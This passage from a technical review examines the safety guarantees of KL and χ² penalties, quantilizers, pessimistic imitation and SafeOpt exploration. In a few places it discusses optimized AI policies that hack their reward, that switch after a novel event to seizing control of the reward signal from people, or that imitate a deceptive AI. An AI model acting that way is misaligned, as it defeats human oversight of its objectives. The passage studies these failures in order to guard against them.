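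$$x\ \le\ \frac{b+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

With a budget of 10 nats, an event with a base probability of one in a million can reach a probability of at most 0.763, and one with a base probability of one in a trillion can still reach 0.386. Making the event a million times rarer only about halves the limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the base probability. Keeping the event below 1% with this budget would require a base probability under about 10⁻⁴³⁷. Cutting the budget to about 0.08 nats would also keep the one-in-a-million event below 1%.

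The budget covers the whole output, so even a divergence of 0.02 nats per token (the unit of text a language model produces at each step) adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

A penalty with a fixed weight can be safer than a budget. With weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward, and then rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no action becomes more than exp(R/λ) times as likely as it was under the base policy, which is the same kind of limit a quantilizer provides. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. However, reward models often have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also points out that developers often adjust λ during training to hit a target divergence. In that case, only the weaker budget bound applies.

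Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy take a catastrophic action 10% of the time even if the trusted policy never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the score gain probability, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that the base policy would never take.

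### Close to the base policy but far from the trusted one

Imitation training rewards the base policy for giving high probability to what the trusted policy did. With enough data, this makes KL(τ‖π₀) small. That divergence is an average over the trusted policy's actions, so training barely penalises the base policy for giving a little probability to actions the trusted policy never takes.

Safety requires KL(π‖τ) to be small instead, and this is an average over what the optimized policy does. It follows from the definitions that

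$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\tau(a)}\right].$$

The penalty controls the first term. The second term measures how much the copy overstates the trusted policy's probabilities for the actions the optimizer prefers. It plays the same role as the excess error along the learned policy's path in offline reinforcement learning, and imitation training does not limit it.

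KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not bound the third. In a two-action counterexample from Cohen and colleagues, the trusted policy τ never takes the bad action, while the base policy π₀ and the optimized policy π both take it with probability 0.005. Then KL(τ‖π₀) is about 0.005 and KL(π‖π₀) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite. Even if π took the bad action every time, KL(π‖π₀) would be only log 200, or about 5.3 nats, which a 10-nat limit would allow.

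Even if KL(τ‖π₀) is a millionth of a nat, the copy π₀ can give a total probability of about one in a million to actions that the trusted policy τ never takes. A policy that is allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from the copy can then raise that probability to 76%.

### An ideal imitator in an unprecedented situation

Cohen and colleagues prove a result about the best imitator that theory offers, which suggests that better learning is not the answer. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model of the data. Each model gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it. The imitator, written ξ, watches people act for some time and then predicts what they would do next.

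Let E be an event that has never happened before and now happens. Let K(·) stand for the length of the shortest program that describes something, and let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach from this point. The theorem says that for any target v below V*, some policy has expected utility above v and a divergence from ξ of less than

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(\text{history})\big)+d$$

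bits, where U is now the utility function and d is a constant for some fixed code. The third term is the length of a number that the construction needs as an input, and choosing v well can make that number simpler.

The proof builds a rival to every model of human behaviour:

1. Take any program that predicts what people do. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
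2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Adding up all these rivals, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief is on the high-utility policy when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, and the divergence cannot exceed Δ bits.

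The KL penalty for the switch does not grow with the number of steps that follow. If Δ were 100 bits, the penalty would be at most 69 nats, whether the policy then ran for an hour or a decade. An optimizer can also wait until something new happens before switching, because imitating the base policy until then incurs no penalty.

More training data helps very little. It rules out the simplest unprecedented events, but other simple ones keep arriving. For example, reaching step one billion is unprecedented when it happens and easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, and the safe KL budget grows no faster than this complexity.

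The theorem can matter even with a budget of 10 nats (about 14 bits, or less than two characters of code), because a policy can switch with some probability instead of always switching. At Δ = 100 bits, this budget allows switching with a probability of at least 14%, and even at 10,000 bits it allows 0.14%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the high-utility policy does. Cohen and colleagues have in mind systems that could get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal away from people.

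This can happen even when the imitator is well trained and not overconfident, because it cannot rule the switch out. Solomonoff induction favours simple explanations, and "from now on, maximise this" is one. In the offline proofs, the danger came from error bars that were too small, whereas here the uncertainty is right but averaging over it allows the optimizer to act.

The theorem does rely on an idealised learner that nobody can run, and a trained network may not distribute its belief this way. It also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it. (An experiment by Cohen and colleagues with the language model Mixtral did produce a mild version of the same pattern.)

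### Taking the minimum over plausible models

Suppose the imitator is 99% sure that a person would never take some action and 1% sure that they always would. If the base policy uses the average probability, 0.01, the KL penalty for always taking the action is 4.6 nats. If it uses the minimum of the two probabilities, which is zero, the penalty for taking the action at all is infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose using the minimum as the base policy.

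*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents the method. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

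For example, suppose there are three models and two actions:

| Model | Weight | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.02, the imitator keeps A and B. It continues with probability 0.60, stops with probability 0.05 and asks for help with probability 0.35. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, so it never continues and asks for help with probability 0.95.

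The guarantee is easy to prove if the true model is in the set. The minimum is then never higher than the demonstrator's real probability, so it is in effect a lower confidence bound on the trusted policy's probabilities. A lower reference probability can only increase the divergence, so any policy within budget b of the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the demonstrator and never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

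The same idea would fix the quantilizer. If it never gives an action more than 1/q times this minimum probability, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. Any leftover probability would again go to asking for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. This is a form of uniform coverage because it holds for all steps at once. The designer has to set α well below w without knowing w. The true model also has to be among the candidates. If every candidate gives an action a probability of 0.001 and the demonstrator would never take it, the minimum is also 0.001, so taking the minimum doesn't rule the action out.

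Asking for help becomes rarer over time. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

$$|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. This is finite but can be enormous. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an imitator of a travel agent whose fussy clients leave if their restaurant recommendations are clearly not what they want. It had about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models had equal prior weight, the formula would give a limit of about 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator asked for help only about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. So the method can work far better than its proof, at least when the true model is among the candidates.

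They also bound how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator acts on its own for a long time. An event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator, but the bound falls only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator. This result also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

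Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. An ensemble of imitators is an obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Such an argument would again depend on the quality of an uncertainty estimate. The method also limits performance, because a system that may only do what a demonstrator might do cannot make full use of superhuman ability.

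### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is exactly right. Kwa and colleagues study a reward equal to the true utility plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur under the base policy. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential function of t.

With a heavy tail, a policy can gain any amount of expected reward at almost no KL cost. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the expected reward. The cost is roughly

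$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases. The table shows two examples with c = 10.

| Chance of exceeding t under the base policy | t | New chance of exceeding t | Reward gained | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
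| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

If the true utility has a light tail, such a small divergence barely changes its average, so the policy has a very high reward but is no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that all the optimization was wasted, not necessarily that it did harm. The theorem proves that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training may well find others.

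When the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails, the result reverses. As the penalty weakens, the expected utility of the best policy grows without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit.

Independence between error and utility is essential. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet almost all extremely high rewards come from large errors on mediocre outputs, so selecting harder can't push the average utility above 1. This example adapts one by Kwa and colleagues, who also suspect that this kind of dependence explains why real reward models go wrong.

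They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Scores were roughly normal for Starling on 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, and for Pythia on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring text, but producing the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

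These tests are reassuring about the two models, though they measured the tail of the reward rather than that of the error. Tens of thousands of samples also provide little information about outputs as rare as one in a trillion, and the adversarial search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, capping the profits and losses counted in a trading system's reward would remove its incentive to seek profits or avoid losses beyond the cap.

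### Penalties based on the χ² divergence

One response is to replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so making a rare action common increases χ² far more than KL. If the χ² divergence is at most c, an event with base probability p has probability at most p + √(c p(1 − p)) under the new policy.

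To compare the limits fairly, suppose a designer sets each just loose enough to allow any quantilizer with q = 1/22,026. The highest probability that a bad event can reach is then:

| Limit on the policy | Base probability 10⁻⁶ | Base probability 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| KL at most 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| χ² at most about 22,025 | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| No action more than 22,026 times likelier | 0.022 | 0.000000022 |

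With a limit on χ², average accuracy under the base policy also limits the average error under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the base policy. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and χ² is 3, the average error cannot exceed 0.2. A KL limit gives no such guarantee when errors have heavy tails.

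Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They change one function in the training objective to add a χ² penalty. They prove that the amount of data the new method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy the method is compared with, as in Jin and colleagues' offline guarantee. Earlier guarantees for the KL version required data that cover every candidate policy. The new guarantee assumes that a numerical score explains people's preferences, and they prove that no method can achieve it without that assumption.

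In their setting, the base policy is the language model that generated the answers, so the developer knows its probabilities exactly. The proof therefore covers errors in the reward, but not errors in a base policy meant to imitate a trusted person. If such an imitation gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.001, taking that action every time incurs a χ² penalty of 999, compared with a KL penalty of 6.9 nats. The χ² penalty is a much stronger deterrent, though it is still finite.

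Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption, that the reward has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. They apply the χ² penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits over time, and prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A bound of this kind follows from the same inequality. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

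$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the correlation is 0.8, the measured gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the same measured gain doesn't guarantee any improvement.

In four test environments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on action probabilities. But they could not compute the χ² divergence directly, so they trained a second network to estimate it. The guarantee holds only if that network is accurate for whatever states the optimizer reaches.

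### Whether quantilizing adds safety

A quantilizer never has a better guarantee than the base policy it samples from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, concludes that it therefore adds little. The post argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more capable. Asking for exceptional results may lead a language model to imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant scientist. Picking the best of 1,000 samples also takes 1,000 times as much computation for only about 10 bits of selection, and a larger model might be a better use of that computation.

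A commenter on the post replied that this is the wrong comparison. When the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search freely for the highest score. The commenter considers an unsafe base distribution a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and selection.

The bound supports the reply on the first point, because the expected harm from one action by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is no greater than that from 100 actions by the base policy. If people already take 100 such actions without worry, the risk is acceptable. An unrestricted search has no comparable limit. If the base policy is learned, though, the bound is based on 100 actions by a copy of the trusted person, who might act differently.

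Carey's experiments compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with systems that simply maximised the score. They used versions of three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the true goal. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing video pinball. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than the score maximisers in all three. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

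Heavy-tailed errors can also make quantilization safe but useless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average utility back to that of the base policy. A quantilizer with a very small q selects this way.

A very accurate imitation creates a further difficulty. If a person would almost certainly do one thing in a given situation, an accurate copy predicts that action with near certainty, and a quantilizer has nothing to choose between unless q is extremely small. A less certain copy offers more options, but some of them come only from the copy's uncertainty about what the person would do. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

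## Proofs for safe exploration

In safe exploration, unlike in offline learning and imitation, the system collects its own data, so each trial must be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each pattern x has an unknown value f(x), which the system measures with noise, and the system must never try a pattern whose value is below a threshold h.

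### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A function called the kernel, k(x,x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. It usually falls toward zero with distance, so a measurement provides much information about nearby inputs and little about distant ones. After t measurements, the prediction μ and the posterior standard deviation σ are

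$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here y_t lists the measured values, K_t holds the covariances among the measured inputs, k_t(x) holds their covariances with x, and λ is the noise variance used in the calculation. The measured values appear only in the formula for μ. With a fixed kernel, σ therefore depends only on where the system has measured, so surprising results do not widen the error bars. With a linear kernel and λ = 1, σ equals Jin and colleagues' width without its multiplier.

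SafeOpt uses the error band μ ± βσ, where β is a multiplier, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a few inputs known to be safe.
2. Compute the band at every input. Keep the highest lower bound ℓ(x) and the lowest upper bound found so far.
3. Add an input x′ to the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h. Here d is distance and L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast f can change with distance.
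4. Within the safe set, find the inputs that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set.
5. Try whichever of these inputs has the widest band, then update the model and repeat.

For example, if h is 0, L is 2 and the lower bound at a safe input is 0.6, every input within a distance of 0.3 is added to the safe set. A popular variant does not use L and admits any input whose own lower bound is at least h.

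### Safety from uniform coverage

Suppose the lower bounds hold at every input and every step. In the variant, any input that the system tries then satisfies f(x) ≥ ℓ(x) ≥ h, so it is safe. The original rule needs one more inequality:

$$f(x')\ \ge\ f(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ \ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h.$$

The argument uses no other property of Gaussian processes, so any method that produces valid lower bounds would work. If L is correct, the chance of ever running an unsafe trial is at most the chance that some lower bound fails.

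As in the offline proofs, the bounds must hold at every input, not only on average. They must also hold at every step, because a single wrong bound can cause harm. If a lower bound is too high by e, the trial's value can be as much as e below the threshold. SafeOpt also keeps the highest lower bound it has found, so an input admitted by mistake stays in the safe set. If a later band lies entirely below an earlier one at the same input, at least one must be wrong, but the bands may overlap even when one is wrong.

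SafeOpt is designed to try uncertain inputs, often near the edge of the safe set, where its confidence band depends more on the kernel and less on nearby data.

Sui and colleagues also prove that, after a finite number of trials, SafeOpt finds an input within a chosen margin of the best one it can reach safely. It may never find a better input that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones.

### How wide the band must be

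Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that the band holds at all inputs and steps with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

The noise must be sub-Gaussian with constant R, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any noise with mean zero that always lies between −R and R meets this condition.

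The second ingredient, γ, is the most information about the function that the system could have gained from the same number of measurements, wherever it took them. It plays the same role as the logarithm of the number of candidates in the Bonferroni correction. There may be infinitely many inputs, but the function's values at those inputs are correlated, and Sui and colleagues describe γ as the effective number of degrees of freedom. For the common squared exponential kernel, γ grows only as a power of ln t.

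The constant B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the kernel's space. This space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, and limits of such sums. For a finite sum,

$$f=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(\cdot,x_i),\qquad \|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes quickly relative to the kernel. Suppose two nearby inputs each have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm of about 1.0, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 14.1.

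The norm appears in β because even noiseless measurements leave the function uncertain between the measured points. Without noise, the error at x can be as large as the norm times σ(x), and some function with that norm reaches this limit.

With R = 0.1, γ = 10, δ = 0.01 and B = 10, β is about 10.6. Reducing δ to one in a million gives much stronger protection against unlucky noise and raises β only to 10.7. But if the function's true norm is 20, then B, the first term of β, should be 20, and reducing δ doesn't correct that error.

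The formula in the original SafeOpt paper has much larger constants and, with the same norm, γ and δ, gives a multiplier of nearly 1,000 at the tenth trial. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that implementations instead set the multiplier to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee and led to unsafe trials in their simulations. They recommend a formula from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis that still requires B but replaces γ with the information from the inputs actually tried, which is easy to compute.

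### A correct posterior does not certify one function

If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the posterior gives a 95% chance that f(x) lies within 1.96σ of μ(x) at any one input chosen without regard to the results. This probability covers both the noise and the random draw of f. In Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, f is fixed and only the noise is random. They call the Gaussian process "only an aid to algorithm design".

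Suppose a stimulation pattern's value varies between patients according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system takes one measurement per patient, with noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The correct posterior has a mean of half the measured value and a standard deviation of 0.71. Across all patients, the lower end of the 95% interval is above the true value 2.5% of the time, as it should be. For a patient whose true value is −2, this happens in 22% of repeated measurements, because the prior pulls the estimate toward zero. Errors are less frequent for patients with higher values, so the average remains 2.5%.

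The posterior is correct here, and a clinic that treats many patients could reasonably rely on the average, but that one patient does not get a 97.5% guarantee. The theorem's guarantee holds for each function because B is large enough to cover the worst function with that norm.

The prior does not supply a value for B either. On a grid of N inputs, the squared norm of a function drawn from the Gaussian process averages N. A typical draw therefore has a norm of about 100 on a grid of 10,000 inputs, and a finer grid gives a larger norm. For the usual kernels on a continuous range of inputs, a draw almost surely has an infinite norm, so the theorem does not cover it.

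### Bounding the norm

Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways. For many kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid oscillations. But an engineer who knows how a robot behaves cannot turn that knowledge into a number for B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that established engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a reliable limit. Many other uses of kernels avoid the problem because they only require the norm to be finite, whereas SafeOpt needs a number before its first trial.

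Choosing a very large B is impractical. If μ is 0.5 above the threshold at some input and σ is 0.1, the variant without L admits the input only if β is at most 5. With B = 10, the system might never leave its starting set. Lowering B to 2 might let it explore freely, but the guarantee would not hold if the true norm were 10.

A finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit on the function's norm, so data alone cannot establish an upper limit. Among all functions that pass through noiseless measurements, one has the smallest norm, which can be computed. The true function's norm is at least that large, but it could be far larger if the function has a narrow dip between two measured inputs, and such a dip could also make an input unsafe.

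Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) try to estimate the norm by extrapolation in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and each time calculate the smallest norm consistent with the measurements. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel's space requires, the gap between this norm and the true one shrinks at a predictable rate. One algorithm fits a curve to the sequence of norms and extrapolates it to zero grid spacing. A second fits a curve to the sizes of the successive changes and adds up the predicted remaining changes to estimate an upper bound on the norm.

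Wenzel and colleagues tested both on functions with known norms, using up to 513 points in one dimension. The estimated upper limits were within about 0.5% of the true norms, but in one case the estimate (4.49873) was slightly below the true norm (4.49880). That shortfall is negligible in practice, but it shows that a fitted curve does not give a strict bound. They call the use of finitely many points partly heuristic.

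The method also assumes noiseless measurements and safe access to the whole range of inputs. Someone exploring a physical system usually has neither, and the purpose of SafeOpt is to avoid measuring unsafe inputs. The method suits problems such as replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation, where engineers can safely run the slow program on any input. The method needs a dense grid, which limits it to a few dimensions, and it does not cover the popular Gaussian (squared exponential) kernel.

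Fiedler and colleagues take a different approach and base safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a strict limit on the noise.

### Using the wrong kernel

Most kernels have a length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between two inputs falls with distance. The squared exponential kernel is exp(−d²/2l²), where l is the length scale. Suppose the right length scale is 0.25 but the designer uses 1. After one noiseless measurement, the two values give these standard deviations:

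| Distance from the measured input | σ with l = 0.25 | σ with l = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

Close to the measured input, where SafeOpt looks for new safe inputs, the longer length scale makes σ almost four times too small. A larger B could in principle make up for this, because a rapidly varying function has a larger norm under a kernel with a longer length scale. But the function may not belong to that kernel's space, in which case no finite B is large enough. On a finite grid, every function has a finite norm under this kernel, but the norm may be very large.

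Choosing a length scale that is too short is safer than choosing one that is too long. A function that belongs to the space for one length scale also belongs to the space for any shorter one, and in n dimensions halving the length scale raises the function's norm by at most a factor of 2^(n/2). The designer still has to allow for that increase, and the system will explore more slowly because each measurement provides less information about nearby points.

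The choice of kernel matters even among kernels that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof requires a known bound on the norm of the function itself, and the norms of closer and closer approximations can grow without limit.

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, practitioners often refit the length scale as data arrive. The safety proof assumes a kernel fixed in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for refitted kernels are only slowly emerging. Refitting also changes the norm, so a value of B chosen for the old kernel may be wrong for the new one. Early data could be especially misleading because they come from a small safe region. If the function is flat there, refitting will favour a long length scale and narrow the band just outside the region, where the function may be steep. Some search methods cope with a wrong kernel,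 but Fiedler and colleagues note that these may try unsafe inputs.

### Proofs with other assumptions

Several recent methods relax the assumption about noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) assumes that the designer can draw samples from the noise distribution, which may have heavy tails or vary between inputs. At each trial, the method draws many noise values and uses the largest as a limit on the real noise. With one unknown function, 71 draws at the first trial give over 99.9% confidence that the real noise exceeds this limit at most 10% of the time.

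That 10% applies to each trial separately, so over 20 independent trials, the chance that at least one noise value exceeds its limit could be as high as 88%. The paper's proof does not account for this. A single excess does not necessarily invalidate the band, because the band depends on the combined size of all the noise values. The method still requires a known norm.

In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) separate the error due to unexplored inputs from the error due to noise. The first part is still proportional to B. They bound the second for several kinds of noise, including correlated noise. Weaker assumptions about the noise can make this second bound much larger. With a grid of 1,000 points and a failure probability of 0.001 at a single step, the noise multiplier is about 5.5 for sub-Gaussian noise but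 about 1,400 if the designer knows only the variance.

Their proof also assumes the measured inputs are fixed in advance. But SafeOpt chooses each input based on earlier noisy results, a dependence that Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof allows for.

Another approach drops the norm and treats the unknown function as random. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) generates random functions consistent with the measurements and uses the lowest and highest values at each input as the band. The functions may have jumps. In an example with 1,000 inputs, the standard theorem requires 21,338 random functions for a 90% guarantee. A refinement that counts how many of the functions determine the band gave a sufficient band from 674 functions, after drawing 1,877 in total.

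The proof assumes that the real function comes from the same distribution as the generated ones, so its guarantee holds on average over functions and for each step separately. The designer must also choose how to make the random functions fit the data, and the resulting distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior. If the generated functions are all smoother than the real one, drawing more of them does not correct the uncertainty band. The paper leaves the effect of such errors to future work.

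*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends safe exploration to policies that take many actions in a row. The unknown function is now the system's dynamics, meaning how each action changes its state. Finding the worst case among all plausible dynamics is usually intractable, so the method draws random models of the dynamics and accepts only policies whose expected cost is low enough in every one. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, so an accepted policy should also have a low enough expected cost in the real system. Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, a single run may still go badly.

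This method avoids the worst-case search but still assumes a known norm limit B. It also requires a starting policy that is safe under all the dynamics the prior knowledge allows. The proof requires a number of models that grows exponentially with B². For a system with one state variable and a 1% chance of failure, that is more than a million models for B = 5 and more than 10²² for B = 10.

Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice. For high-dimensional problems, including a remote-controlled race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The error band and the required number of models do not apply to such an ensemble.

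## Theory of how approximate posteriors go wrong

Computing the exact posterior of a large neural network is impractical, so engineers approximate it with methods such as ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximation or variational inference. A pessimistic rule then uses the spread of the approximate posterior's predictions as the error bar. This error bar can be too small because the model class excludes the truth, the approximation leaves out part of the uncertainty, the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, or an optimizer selects cases where the estimate is wrong. Computing the posterior more accurately would reduce only the errors that come from the approximation.

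### When every model in the class is wrong

Suppose a clinic has records of doses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true benefit of dose x is 2x − x², which peaks at a dose of 1 and turns negative above 2. Each measurement of the benefit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst fits a straight line to the records, and with plenty of records the line is close to x + 1/6. Its error is at most 1/6 within the recorded range, but at dose 3 it predicts a benefit of 3.17, while the true value is −3.

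With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at dose x after n records is about

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+12\,(x-0.5)^2}.$$

| Records | Standard deviation at dose 3 | Error at dose 3 | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.087 | 6.17 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 0.0087 | 6.17 | 710 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00087 | 6.17 | 7,100 |

If the prior gives no weight to the truth, the posterior cannot either, as *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) points out. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives conditions under which the posterior instead concentrates around the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, so more data make the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves that for a broad class of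 models the posterior also approaches a normal distribution, even when the model is wrong. In the clinic's case, the divergence averages over the recorded doses, so the fit at dose 3 doesn't affect which line is closest.

The posterior can have the wrong width even for the candidate closest to the truth. Suppose an analyst estimates an average from n measurements and assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. The posterior variance is 1/n, but the estimate varies with a variance of 4/n, so a 95% interval contains the true average 67% of the time. If the noise variance is really 0.25, the interval almost always contains it. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that intervals from a wrong model can be either overconfident or too cautious, depending on the truth.

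With many parameters, the posterior covariance and the covariance that would give correct coverage are two different matrices. *Variational bagging* (2025) writes them as V⁻¹ and V⁻¹DV⁻¹, where V measures the curvature of the log-likelihood and D the variability of its gradient. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level, and compares ways to correct it by raising the likelihood to a single power. A power of 1/4 would fix the example with a noise variance of 4. But *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) defines a well-calibrated interval as one that covers the best-fitting parameter at the stated rate. For the clinic, such an interval at dose 3 would reliably contain the best fit's prediction, 3.17.

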